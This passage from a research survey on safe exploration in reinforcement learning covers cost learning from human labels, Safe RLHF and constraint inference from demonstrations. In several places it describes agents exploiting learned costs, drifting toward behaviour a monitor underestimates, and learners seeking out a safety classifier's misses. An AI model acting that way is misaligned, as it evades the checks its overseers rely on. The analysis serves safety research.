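| CarCircle2 | 28.3 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 14.4 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
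| HalfCheetah | 2.1 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 29.1 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 10.3 | 0.3 | 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS stayed below the budget of 25 on average in all twelve tasks, which even the agent given the true cost did not. But each average covers eight training runs. In Walker2d, the runs had a mean of 24.1 and a standard deviation of 3.9, so some of the trained agents probably exceeded the budget. RLSF was safer and earned more reward than TraCeS in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but it used more labels. A simpler model that estimated one cost per step and one overall budget did much worse on some tasks, averaging 284 violations in Hopper.

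Before the agent took its first step, TraCeS also trained the safety model on labelled recordings from an existing collection until it was about 95 per cent accurate. Those recordings included unsafe behaviour, so the first harm had already happened in someone else's simulation.

Low and Kumar found that the penalty learned for each step usually peaked just after the 25th violation, with smaller peaks after others. This is correct given the labels, which depend on whether the total exceeds 25. But the script is least like a person at this threshold, because a person could hardly watch a 500-step run and reliably tell 25 boundary crossings from 26.

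### What a comparison leaves out

People often find it easier to say which of two runs is safer than to judge one run alone. Researchers usually model these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which DROPJ applies to rewards. When the model is applied to learned costs, the probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two runs' costs. Adding 10 to every run's cost doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons alone can rank runs by safety but can't show where "unsafe" begins.

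Li and colleagues want to learn constraints that nobody can write down, so they also collect a safe or unsafe label for each run. They treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the safety threshold, whose learned cost they set to 0. A run with a learned cost of C is safe with probability 1/(1 + e^C), which is above one half when C is negative.

Even a perfect ranking with a correctly placed threshold can mislead the agent, because the usual constraint limits the average cost over many runs. Suppose the limit is 20, nine of every ten runs have a true cost of 10, and the tenth has a true cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy breaks the limit. A learned cost function might give the nine safe runs −1 each and the tenth 5. It ranks and labels every run correctly, but its average is −0.4, so the agent concludes that the policy is within the limit.

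Li and colleagues argue that real costs often look like this because one accident, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, tends to lead to others. The standard model tends to produce a more symmetrical spread of costs, so it underestimates the costs of the worst runs.

Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the threshold, which pushes unsafe runs further from it. The loss for the labels becomes

L = −E[y log σ(−C) + (1 − y) log σ(C − δ)],

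where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and δ is the width of the zone. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, the standard loss pushes the cost upwards with a strength of 0.27. With δ = 1, the strength is 0.5. If this raises the tenth run in the example from 5 to 10, the average becomes 0.1 and the agent correctly treats the policy as unsafe.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher costs than standard training does, but not that those costs are high enough. If the tenth run had a true cost of 60 instead of 150, the average would be 15 and the policy would be acceptable, but the correct labels and comparisons would be the same. Choosing δ is therefore partly a guess about how costly the unsafe runs are. During training, the algorithm adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the labelled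 share is one in ten in both.

The full loss also includes the comparisons and a term that encourages the network to spread its costs out, since an agent learns slowly when costs are all alike. In a task where the agent must reach a goal among obstacles, removing this term reduced the final reward from 23.4 to 20.7.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. Each task used 20,000 queries, 18,000 of them before the agent began training, and a script answered them using the hidden cost. As a baseline, the researchers also trained agents on a cost learned from the same kind of comparisons and labels but without a dead zone, as in Safe RLHF. The table shows the true cost of the trained agents.

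| Task | Limit | True cost known | With dead zone | Without dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

Without the dead zone, agents exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. RLSF was safe but collected little reward in the last three tasks. In Goal, its reward was 5.8, compared with 23.4 for the dead-zone method. Chirra and colleagues had got far better results on a similar task, but they used a label for every step.

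The 18,000 early queries showed behaviour from an agent trained on the true cost. Nobody could train such an agent in a real application, because the true cost is what the method is supposed to find. The most useful width, δ = 1, was also identified by comparison with the true costs. A width of δ = 2 made the agents too cautious.

### How a learned limit fails under training

In the Goal task without the dead zone, the agent's average learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the learned limit of 0, but its true cost was 27, above the limit of 20. Someone monitoring only the learned cost would have missed this violation.

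Testing accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. In Button, the cost function without the dead zone was slightly more accurate than the one with it (82 against 80 per cent), but its agent exceeded the limit by more than a quarter.

One explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that the cost function underestimates the worst runs. They applied the different cost functions to the same 5,000 runs in the Goal task. The true average cost was above the limit, while the standard model's average was below it. That error does not depend on what any particular agent has learned to do.

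But training can add errors. An agent that maximises reward under a learned cost function drifts towards behaviour whose cost the function underestimates, much as the Road Runner agent found the position that its Blocker missed. When Li and colleagues stopped updating the cost function during training, the true cost in Goal rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the limit, and the reward rose too. In Push, the cost rose from 34.9 to 37.5, but results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Labelling the agent's latest behaviour therefore seems worthwhile, although each label still comes after the behaviour has happened.

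### Safe RLHF and language models

A language model's response is simpler than a robot's run because Safe RLHF usually treats the whole response as a single action, so the label applies to exactly what the model did. A harmful response written during training also reaches a labeller instead of a customer, which makes it much easier to accept learning from harm after it has occurred.

In Safe RLHF, people compare each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each response as safe or unsafe. The comparisons are separate because a response can be both helpful and harmful, such as a clear recipe for a poison. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model C, with negative values for safe responses.

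The language model then learns to maximise R − λC, where λ is a multiplier that training adjusts:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·E[C]).

Here η is a step size. λ grows while the average cost is above 0, so harm counts for more, and shrinks when the average falls below 0, so helpfulness counts for more. With λ = 2, a response with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 scores 1, whereas a less helpful one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 scores 4. Most of the robot studies above also use this rule, which is called a Lagrangian update. Like the primal-dual method, it reacts to violations rather than preventing them.

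The limit again applies to an average, so nine harmless responses with a cost of −1 can offset one seriously harmful response with a cost of 8, and λ will still shrink.

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and the original Safe RLHF data, in which people made the comparisons. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the results.

| Training method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Average learned cost |
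|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| With dead zone | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

Safe RLHF clearly improved harmlessness without making the model less helpful. The last two methods scored almost the same on the learned cost, but differed by more than five percentage points in harmlessness according to the judge. That difference is only suggestive, because the experiment was preliminary and used one small model. People provided the training labels, but no person checked whether the final responses were harmful, so these figures would not reveal kinds of harm that the judge misses.

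### Labels from people

A script that reads the hidden cost can label a hazard that no camera shows, and its labels don't vary with fatigue or changes of mind, as a person's might. Experiments with such a script test whether an algorithm can learn from correct answers, but not whether people can give those answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as do Chirra and colleagues, who call for experiments with real people.

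Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, used feedback from people for two simulated driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. Their method, PreSA, learns from comparisons of how well two recorded drives perform the task and from a label marking each drive as safe or unsafe. It adjusts the policy directly, without learning a cost function, making the actions in safe recordings more likely and those in unsafe ones less likely. The researchers expected this to avoid the errors that build up when an agent trains for many steps on a learned reward and cost.

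People also rated drives from the trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 85 per cent of PreSA's drives safe, compared with 63 per cent for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to driving and 77 per cent for a policy trained on a single overall preference that mixed performance and safety. With only 60 drives per method, the gap between 85 and 77 per cent could easily be chance, so these ratings are weaker evidence for asking about safety separately than for choosing PreSA over the Safe RLHF version.

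PreSA learns only from recordings, so the agent causes no harm while it learns. However, the recordings came from partly trained drivers, which would have had accidents on a real road.

Gong and colleagues ran their other experiments with simulated labels. PreSA's average cost was 1.23 times the limit across 21 robot tasks, but within the limit in two other groups of tasks. In four tasks, Gong and colleagues also reversed some of the safety labels at random. PreSA met the limit in all four when no labels were wrong, but exceeded it in two when 30 per cent were wrong.

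Asking many people raises another difficulty, because they want different things. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulate users who compare runs according to their own goals, such as different speeds, but share one safety rule. A single reward model fitted to everyone's answers learns both the rule and the majority's goal, which hinders an agent with a new task. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills that reflect the different users' preferences and let the agent combine them for the new task. Over six tasks, this agent committed only 2 or 3 per cent as many violations as one that pursued only the task, and kept over 90 per cent of the reward of one that knew the safety rule.

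The method assumes that no user would ever trade safety for progress towards a goal. Real drivers disagree about how fast is too fast, and some would accept a little more risk to arrive earlier. When the researchers reversed some of the simulated answers, the agents became less safe but earned almost the same reward, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

Sometimes the person who gives the ratings is also the person at risk. In *ROIAL* (Ames, 2020), three volunteers without disabilities walked in a robotic exoskeleton that moved their legs. They rated each gait on an ordered scale and said which gaits they preferred. The researchers chose these forms of feedback because people give them more reliably than numerical scores.

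The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the user's answers, as SafeOpt does to its sensor readings, to predict how much the user would like each combination of four gait settings. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), it then looks for the gait whose rating would be most informative outside a "region of avoidance", the gaits it predicts the user would dislike. The resulting maps showed where the three users agreed and differed, and which settings affected their answers most.

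This experiment comes closest of the group to safe exploration with a person as the sensor, because the ratings influence which gait the user has to try next. But users have to walk in a gait before rating it, so they must take some bad steps before the model can learn where the region of bad gaits begins. The ratings also measure only how a gait feels at the time. A gait that slowly strains the knee may feel comfortable throughout the session, and the algorithm would then keep recommending it.

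## Evidence from demonstrations: inferring limits from what experts avoid

A person who already knows about a hazard can show a learner how to avoid it, whereas the exoskeleton's wearers had to walk in a bad gait before they could rate it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal. The shorter of two routes crosses a bridge where a lion is waiting, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so the agent learns to take the bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer route. From this detour, the agent can infer that something is wrong with the shorter route, although it has never observed a lion and nobody has been harmed.

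*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the field as inferring, from demonstrations, the implicit constraints that experts follow. Most methods assume the learner knows what the experts were trying to achieve, and look for the constraints that best explain why the experts passed up reward.

### The most probable prohibition

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They model an expert as someone who usually, but not always, takes a good route. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a route ξ and C is a set of prohibitions, the probability of the route is

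P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

if ξ breaks none of the prohibitions, and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all the routes that C allows, and β describes how closely the expert sticks to the best route. Suppose there are only two routes, each step costs one point of reward, β is 1, and the lion's bridge saves two steps. Someone who faced no prohibition would cross it 88 per cent of the time. The chance that three such people would all take the long way is about 0.002, whereas with the bridge forbidden it is 1.

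Forbidding something removes the routes that involve it, which makes the remaining routes more probable. If the removed routes had a combined probability of p, N demonstrations that avoid them become (1 − p)^(−N) times more probable. The best prohibition therefore removes the routes with the largest combined probability without ruling out any that an expert took.

Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one prohibition at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next prohibition would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated routes. They prove that this method cannot do much worse than the best combination. For example, three prohibitions chosen this way remove at least 70 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of three.

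They first tried the method on a grid of 81 cells, with 100 simulated demonstrations of routes from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The prohibitions it inferred were real, but it missed some. With fewer demonstrations, it inferred more that did not exist. In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers estimated the reward from people who had crossed the same floor when it was empty. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

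### From a grid to a robot

A program can check every cell of a small grid, but not every state of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state takes 113 numbers to describe. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the list of prohibitions with a neural network that scores each action in each state from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). They train an agent to earn reward while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids. Then they adjust the network to raise its scores on the experts' runs and lower them on the agent's runs, and repeat both steps. Once the agent behaves like the experts, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra training term favours high scores, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

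The hidden rule in the robot experiments was to stay out of the area behind the starting point, where the robots would otherwise tend to go because they move backwards more easily than forwards. With 45 expert runs, the Ant learned to match the expert's reward and obey the rule, as did an agent trained with a variant of a standard imitation method. The researchers then gave the rule learned by each method to other robots, including an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the rule from their own method let these robots perform like experts. The imitation variant's rule also prevented violations, but it forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than one trained without the rule.

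This training loop needs an agent that keeps breaking the rule until the network has learned it. That is harmless in a simulator, but *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many realistic applications provide only demonstrations, with no environment to practise in. Other methods learn from recordings alone, but the recordings include behaviour that may have broken the rule.

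Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations, from which they learn a model that predicts the effect of each action. They slightly change the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and use the model to predict the result. If the altered version would have received more reward than the expert did, it was presumably forbidden, and they train a network to mark it as unsafe. They prove that this inference is correct if the expert's route was the best permitted one and the predictions of movement and later reward are exact.

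In four simulated mazes, the inferred unsafe area had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one. Overlap here means the area common to both divided by the area that either covers. The main earlier method averaged 0.43, although it had also received possibly unsafe recordings. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent relative to the earlier one. In the best case, they fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand. The new method needed no examples of harm, but the agents it trained were not completely safe, and a one-legged hopping robot still broke its rule on 17.6 steps per thousand. The model is also less reliable in situations unlike the demonstrations, as are the simulators that other researchers build from safe human recordings.

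### Hazards that tempted nobody

One of the rules that Scobee and Sastry's method missed prohibited moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an expert would hardly ever have moved that way even if it were allowed, and the absence of such moves was no evidence of a rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert who faced no prohibition would cross a certain cell in 60 per cent of demonstrations. The probability that ten demonstrations would all avoid it is then 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so ten avoidances are strong evidence that the cell is off limits. If the expert would cross the cell in only 1 per cent of demonstrations even with no prohibition, that probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and ten avoidances are almost no evidence of a prohibition. It would take about 910 demonstrations, all avoiding the cell, to provide evidence as strong as in the first case.

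A new agent with a different goal might cross the second cell on every trip if its destination lies just behind that cell. Nothing the agent learned from the experts would stop it.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the same limit through the reward advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the reward an expert can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a first and then continuing as the expert would. If V(s) is 10 and Q(s, a) is 12 for an action the expert didn't take, the action must be forbidden, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. If Q(s, a) is 8, the expert had no reason to take the action, so avoiding it doesn't show whether it is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' imagined alternatives don't help with such actions, because their method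 keeps only alternatives that would have earned more.

Demonstrations of different tasks help because each task gives the experts a reason to go in a different direction. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot learned the walls of a maze from experts heading for various exits. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty, so they acted as a rule rather than a physical barrier. From demonstrations of one task, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. From all ten, it recovered roughly the right maze.

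Identifying a constraint completely is far harder. Kim and colleagues show that it can take as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, with every expert reaching the limit. For a grid of 81 cells and eight moves, that is 648 policies. They argue that complete identification is rarely necessary, and prove that a learner that has seen enough tasks will be about as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind. But this guarantee is an average over tasks, so a rare task could still lead the learner into a hazard that no expert had reason to approach.

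Another option is to choose the tasks deliberately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks start and goal positions so that the expert's route reduces uncertainty about the constraint. With a start and a goal on opposite sides of the neglected cell, an expert might have crossed it 60 per cent of the time, and ten demonstrations would be enough. But someone then has to work close to a possible hazard and recognise it on arrival.

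### Treating only demonstrated behaviour as safe

These inferences all depend on knowing what the experts wanted, but drivers on the same road have different destinations and tastes. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, an algorithm that requires only that the demonstrations were safe. It treats behaviour as unsafe unless it is a combination of what the experts did.

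CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by the average totals of certain features over a run, with later steps discounted. It assumes that each unknown limit caps some weighted sum of these totals. Suppose one driver's totals for two features are 2 and 8, and another's are 6 and 2. A policy that imitates each driver in half of its runs has totals of 4 and 5. Its weighted sum is halfway between the two drivers' sums for any weights, so if both drivers are within the limit, the policy is too. CoCoRL certifies as safe every policy whose totals mix the demonstrators' totals in any proportions, and searches these policies for the one that does the new task best.

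The method would not certify a policy with totals of 2 and 2, even though that policy looks milder than either driver's, because the second feature might be the distance to the car ahead, where less is worse. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the certified set, there are goals and limits under which every demonstrator acted optimally and that policy is unsafe. So no method could guarantee the safety of a larger set without further assumptions.

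If the features count visits to each cell of a grid, CoCoRL forbids any cell that no expert entered, even if the experts had little reason to enter it. It therefore rules out hazards that the maximum-likelihood method misses, but it also rules out every harmless cell that no expert visited. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to repeating what experts did may do very badly on a new task.

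The experiments only partly address this objection. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL was given demonstrations of cars turning left or right at a junction, and it then had to drive straight on. It did so safely, and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the certified set, and the car fell back on a controller that stops before the junction. Methods that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. CoCoRL stayed safe when the other drivers became aggressive, but perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies did not. It was also safe throughout separate grid experiments with 100 random seeds.

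The demonstrators were programs whose safety the researchers could check. With real drivers, the learner would have to estimate each person's totals from recordings. The theorem for this case requires about 47,000 runs per demonstrator to keep any excess below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, assuming ten features, three limits, 200 demonstrators, a discount of 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of error. The guarantee also fails if the features leave out the hazard.

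### What experts avoid and why

A demonstration also reflects what the demonstrator's machine can do. A truck that needs 40 metres to stop will hit a fallen tree 30 metres ahead, so a careful truck driver never gets into that position. A car that can stop in 20 metres could still avoid the tree. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint inference recovers the failure states together with every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. Experts stay out of both, so we cannot tell from their routes which states are failures and which only make failure unavoidable.

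The proof assumes a perfect learner and experts who eventually visit every state that is safe for them. To test whether the result roughly holds in practice, the researchers used about 200 demonstrations of simulated cars steering round a circular obstacle. The forbidden region that the algorithm learned resembled the calculated region where a collision was inevitable, which was larger for less agile cars.

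A car that uses the truck's limit will stay 40 metres away unnecessarily, and in a crowded place it may find no permitted route. The truck can safely use the car's limit if it plans far enough ahead, but a filter that checks only the next action would brake too late, as the simple Blocker did with the puck. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a limit from each of several machines and forbidding only what all of them avoid.

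Transfer also depends on how the learner represents the limit. Yue and colleagues compare learning a separate cost function with learning the prohibition as a penalty in the reward. In their bounds, the penalty needs 100 times fewer samples when the discount factor is 0.9. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, which cannot happen with a separate cost. For example, a penalty of 5 will deter an agent that gains 3 from a shortcut, but not one that gains 8.

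Experts also avoid things for reasons unrelated to safety. A detour looks the same whether the driver was avoiding a hazard or a toll, and a learner whose reward leaves out the toll will infer that the road is forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by inferring the limits that all experts share together with each expert's own preferences. This should help when one driver dislikes tolls, but not when every driver in the data does.

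A learner can copy what an expert avoids without knowing the reason, which helps when the harm is delayed. For example, a learner can follow a lifeguard who stays in the shade at noon without either of them having to get sunburned first. But not knowing the reason can be fatal when there is a hazard the learner can't detect. Scobee and Sastry's method discards any prohibition that a demonstration contradicts, so if an icy road and a dry one look the same to the learner, a single demonstrated trip along the dry road is enough to make the icy one permitted.

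## The argument that safe exploration reduces to specifying what is unsafe

Blocking actions, labelling runs, judging imagined clips and giving demonstrations are all ways for people to tell a learner what is unsafe. It is tempting to conclude that the field has only one real task, which is to get people's knowledge of hazards into a machine. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. A learner can respect only the safety signal it receives.
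2. For many real hazards, that signal has to come from people.
3. Once the learner has the signal, avoiding the hazard is constrained optimisation, which means earning as much reward as possible while keeping a cost within its limit.
4. The unsolved part of safe exploration is therefore specification.

The strong form of the conclusion is that once we specify what is unsafe, nothing else remains to be solved. The weak form is that nobody can explore safely without a specification, though they may need other things too. Evidence for the weak form can easily be mistaken for evidence for the strong one. For example, the dial with the hidden limit shows that a learner may do harm without the right information, but not that having this information would prevent all harm.

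The first two premises are mostly sound. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point to the first, that a learner starting from nothing has to learn safety constraints through experience, which is a problem in real applications. The first premise needs a qualification, because a learner with no signal about a hazard can still avoid it by distrusting everything new, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does. The second allows for hazards that a cheap sensor would catch. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is doubtful.

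### Specification or robustness

Early surveys of AI safety did not class safe exploration as a specification problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. In the first group, the designer chose the wrong objective. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. Safe exploration belongs to the third group, where the objective is correct and the harm comes from what the learner does not yet know. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

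Their own discussion also includes problems from outside that group. They observe that engineers often avoid the problem by programming a response to each known danger, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid, which is a specification problem. They also warn that an agent may explore too much, or too fast, for a person to check its actions, which is the problem of an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate.

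*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines the distinction more formally. Each of its small grid-based tasks has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers want. A task is a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. The paper classifies safe exploration as a robustness problem.

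Their safe-exploration task places a robot on an island, where it must reach a goal without touching the water. The robot is not waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, and it must keep this distance above zero even while learning. The hazard is therefore fully measured, as in SafeOpt. Without the distance reading, an agent that had never encountered water would have no reason to think the water tiles were dangerous.

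The performance function does not express the safety requirement either. Under the paper's rules, the robot loses one point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A robot that walks into the water on its third step scores −3, while one that stays dry but never finds the goal scores −100. The separate distance reading supplies the safety specification, so the task counts as a robustness problem only because its designers had already specified what is unsafe.

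*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the tasks and still lists the island under robustness because the observed reward equals the safety metric. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) writes a specification for the same island in a formal language, with 100 points for never being in the water and 50 for eventually reaching the goal. Both treatments are reasonable, since the first starts from the finished task and the second looks at how someone might write its reward.

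### The 2019 critique and the reply

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning, which has separate reward and cost functions, as the standard framework for safe exploration. They also report, and try to answer, the clearest version of the reduction argument, which is that somebody still has to design the cost functions and can get them wrong, so the framework is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Alignment here means making an agent behave as its user intends.

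They concede that hand-written costs can fail, but reply that the techniques that learn a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost, so nobody has to write the constraints by hand. They also conjecture that it helps to separate "do" from "don't". A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. If so, prohibitions should be easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks.

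Later results support the claim about transfer better than the claim about learning. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats explicit safety constraints as essential for efficiently transferring what a learner infers from experts. Lindner and colleagues applied constraints inferred on one grid to new goals, and then to a grid where actions had different effects. The constraints stayed safe, but a policy that imitated the demonstrators became unsafe once the effects changed. On ease of learning, however, the bounds of Yue and colleagues favour including the prohibition in the reward. Some prohibitions also transfer less neatly than "do not strike a human", as the truck drivers' limit showed.

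The reply defends constraints against the charge that they are useless for alignment, but it does not claim that specification is the only remaining problem. Ray and colleagues ask how to formulate safety specifications and how to ensure that agents satisfy them throughout exploration. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, tests the second part with 18 simulated tasks, each with a cost function supplied by the designers. They recommend judging an algorithm partly by its average cost over the whole of training. If specification were the only remaining problem, Safety Gym would have been easy. Yet one algorithm designed for constraints, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, did worse than methods that adjust the penalty gradually. Four years later, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still called it a formidable task to guarantee no violations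 during training.

In an online exchange that used Safety Gym as an example, the AI alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about how to classify this work. Hubinger separates two reasons for exploring. A delivery robot that looks down several corridors for the right door is exploring to complete its current delivery, and its reward already gives it an incentive to do that sensibly. But the training algorithm also makes the robot try odd actions to improve later deliveries, and these can ruin the current one. Hubinger thinks research on safe exploration is about making this second kind of exploration less damaging. Hubinger regards constraints as part of the objective in a different notation, and so places constrained optimisation mostly under outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective. Hubinger allows that it is also partly a safe-exploration technique,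 because constraints can restrict what the training algorithm tries.

Shah objects that machine-learning researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent makes no accidental mistakes. For example, engineers may want to train a self-driving car without any collisions, which they can do by using their knowledge to guide training. Shah agrees that the constraints are part of the objective. But Safety Gym counts violations throughout training, and one purpose of its algorithms is to stop an agent from hitting a wall again because it has forgotten the last time. The Pong agents that forgot their penalties had this problem.

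Much of this dispute is about terminology, and neither side claims that safe exploration reduces entirely to specifying what is unsafe. Shah's phrase about the engineer's knowledge helps show why that claim is wrong. An engineer may know that a robot arm must not hit anyone, which is a specification. The engineer may also know that the arm is safe at low speed and how sharply its motion can change from one setting to the next, which are facts about the arm. SafeOpt cannot take a step without these facts, however precisely someone has defined a collision.

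### What a perfect specification leaves unsolved

Suppose a factory gives a maintenance robot a complete and correct rule, that nobody may be scalded, and the robot comes to a valve it has never turned. The robot can't tell from the rule whether this valve releases steam. Premise 3 is true if "the signal" means a correct verdict on every action before the robot takes it, but then whoever supplies the verdicts must already know what every valve does, and the robot has nothing left to discover about the danger. If the signal is only a correct rule about outcomes, the premise is false, because the robot still has to find out which actions lead to those outcomes.

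For some hazards this gap between rule and action hardly exists. *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an entry in Rohin Shah's newsletter, contrasts traffic lights, whose safety constraints somebody can probably state formally, with long-term AI, for which nobody can state what we want. A system that learns to time traffic lights could be barred from ever showing green to two conflicting streams. A simple program could check each setting before it took effect, without predicting anything, because the rule forbids the setting itself. The strong form of the argument is close to the truth here, but it is much less plausible when the harm depends on how the world responds, as it does with stimulation patterns, drug doses and pans of wax.

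In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a learner that has more help than the factory robot. An oracle can label any record of observations and actions, real or made up, as catastrophic or not. The learner can consult the oracle as often as it likes before acting but has no time to do so while acting, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure. The problem can be solved if questions are unlimited. Before each episode, the designers run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic record to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the agent produces none.

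There are too many possible environments to search, since ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences. Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second learner rewarded for finding situations in which the agent causes a catastrophe, but doubts that this would be enough by itself. The set-up also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Even with an oracle to identify what is unsafe, Christiano leaves the design of a practical algorithm as an open problem.

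A short calculation shows how demanding the remaining part can be. Suppose a learner proposes a million actions, one in 1,000 of them hazardous, and a classifier trained on perfect labels checks each one but misses one hazard in 1,000. The expected number of catastrophes is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.

If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent requires a miss rate of about one in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier's miss rate is this low, testers would need it to catch about 300,000 hazardous examples without a miss, whereas the Pong Blocker needed only 120 to learn its rule.

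The result also depends on what the learner proposes. With the same specification and classifier, the expected number of catastrophes falls to 0.01 if only one proposal in 100,000 is hazardous, and rises to 100 if one in ten is. The miss rate may also change from one in 1,000, because a learner may come to seek out the misses, as the Road Runner agent did.

A defender of the strong form could answer that a classifier that ever misses lacks a perfect specification, but this stretches "specification" to cover everything that can go wrong between a correct rule and a safe action. The wax filter had correct labels but a faulty world model. The puck's boundary was exact, but the check came too late. The simulated cancer trials in which every dose was too strong had no safe starting point, and the learner in Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result could not ask its mentor often enough.

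Hubinger's side of the exchange suggests a better defence. An agent that has the right goal but fails by its own standards lacks competence, and making systems competent is ordinary machine learning rather than a safety problem. This may be a sensible way to divide work between research groups. But a learner becomes competent by practising, and safe exploration is about preventing harm to people nearby during that practice, such as a car hitting someone before it has learned to drive well.

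The strong form does hold where no single mistake matters much. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that a good objective is then nearly sufficient, because designers can keep retraining the system on its latest decisions before the errors add up. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within the order of

ρ·k·√T,

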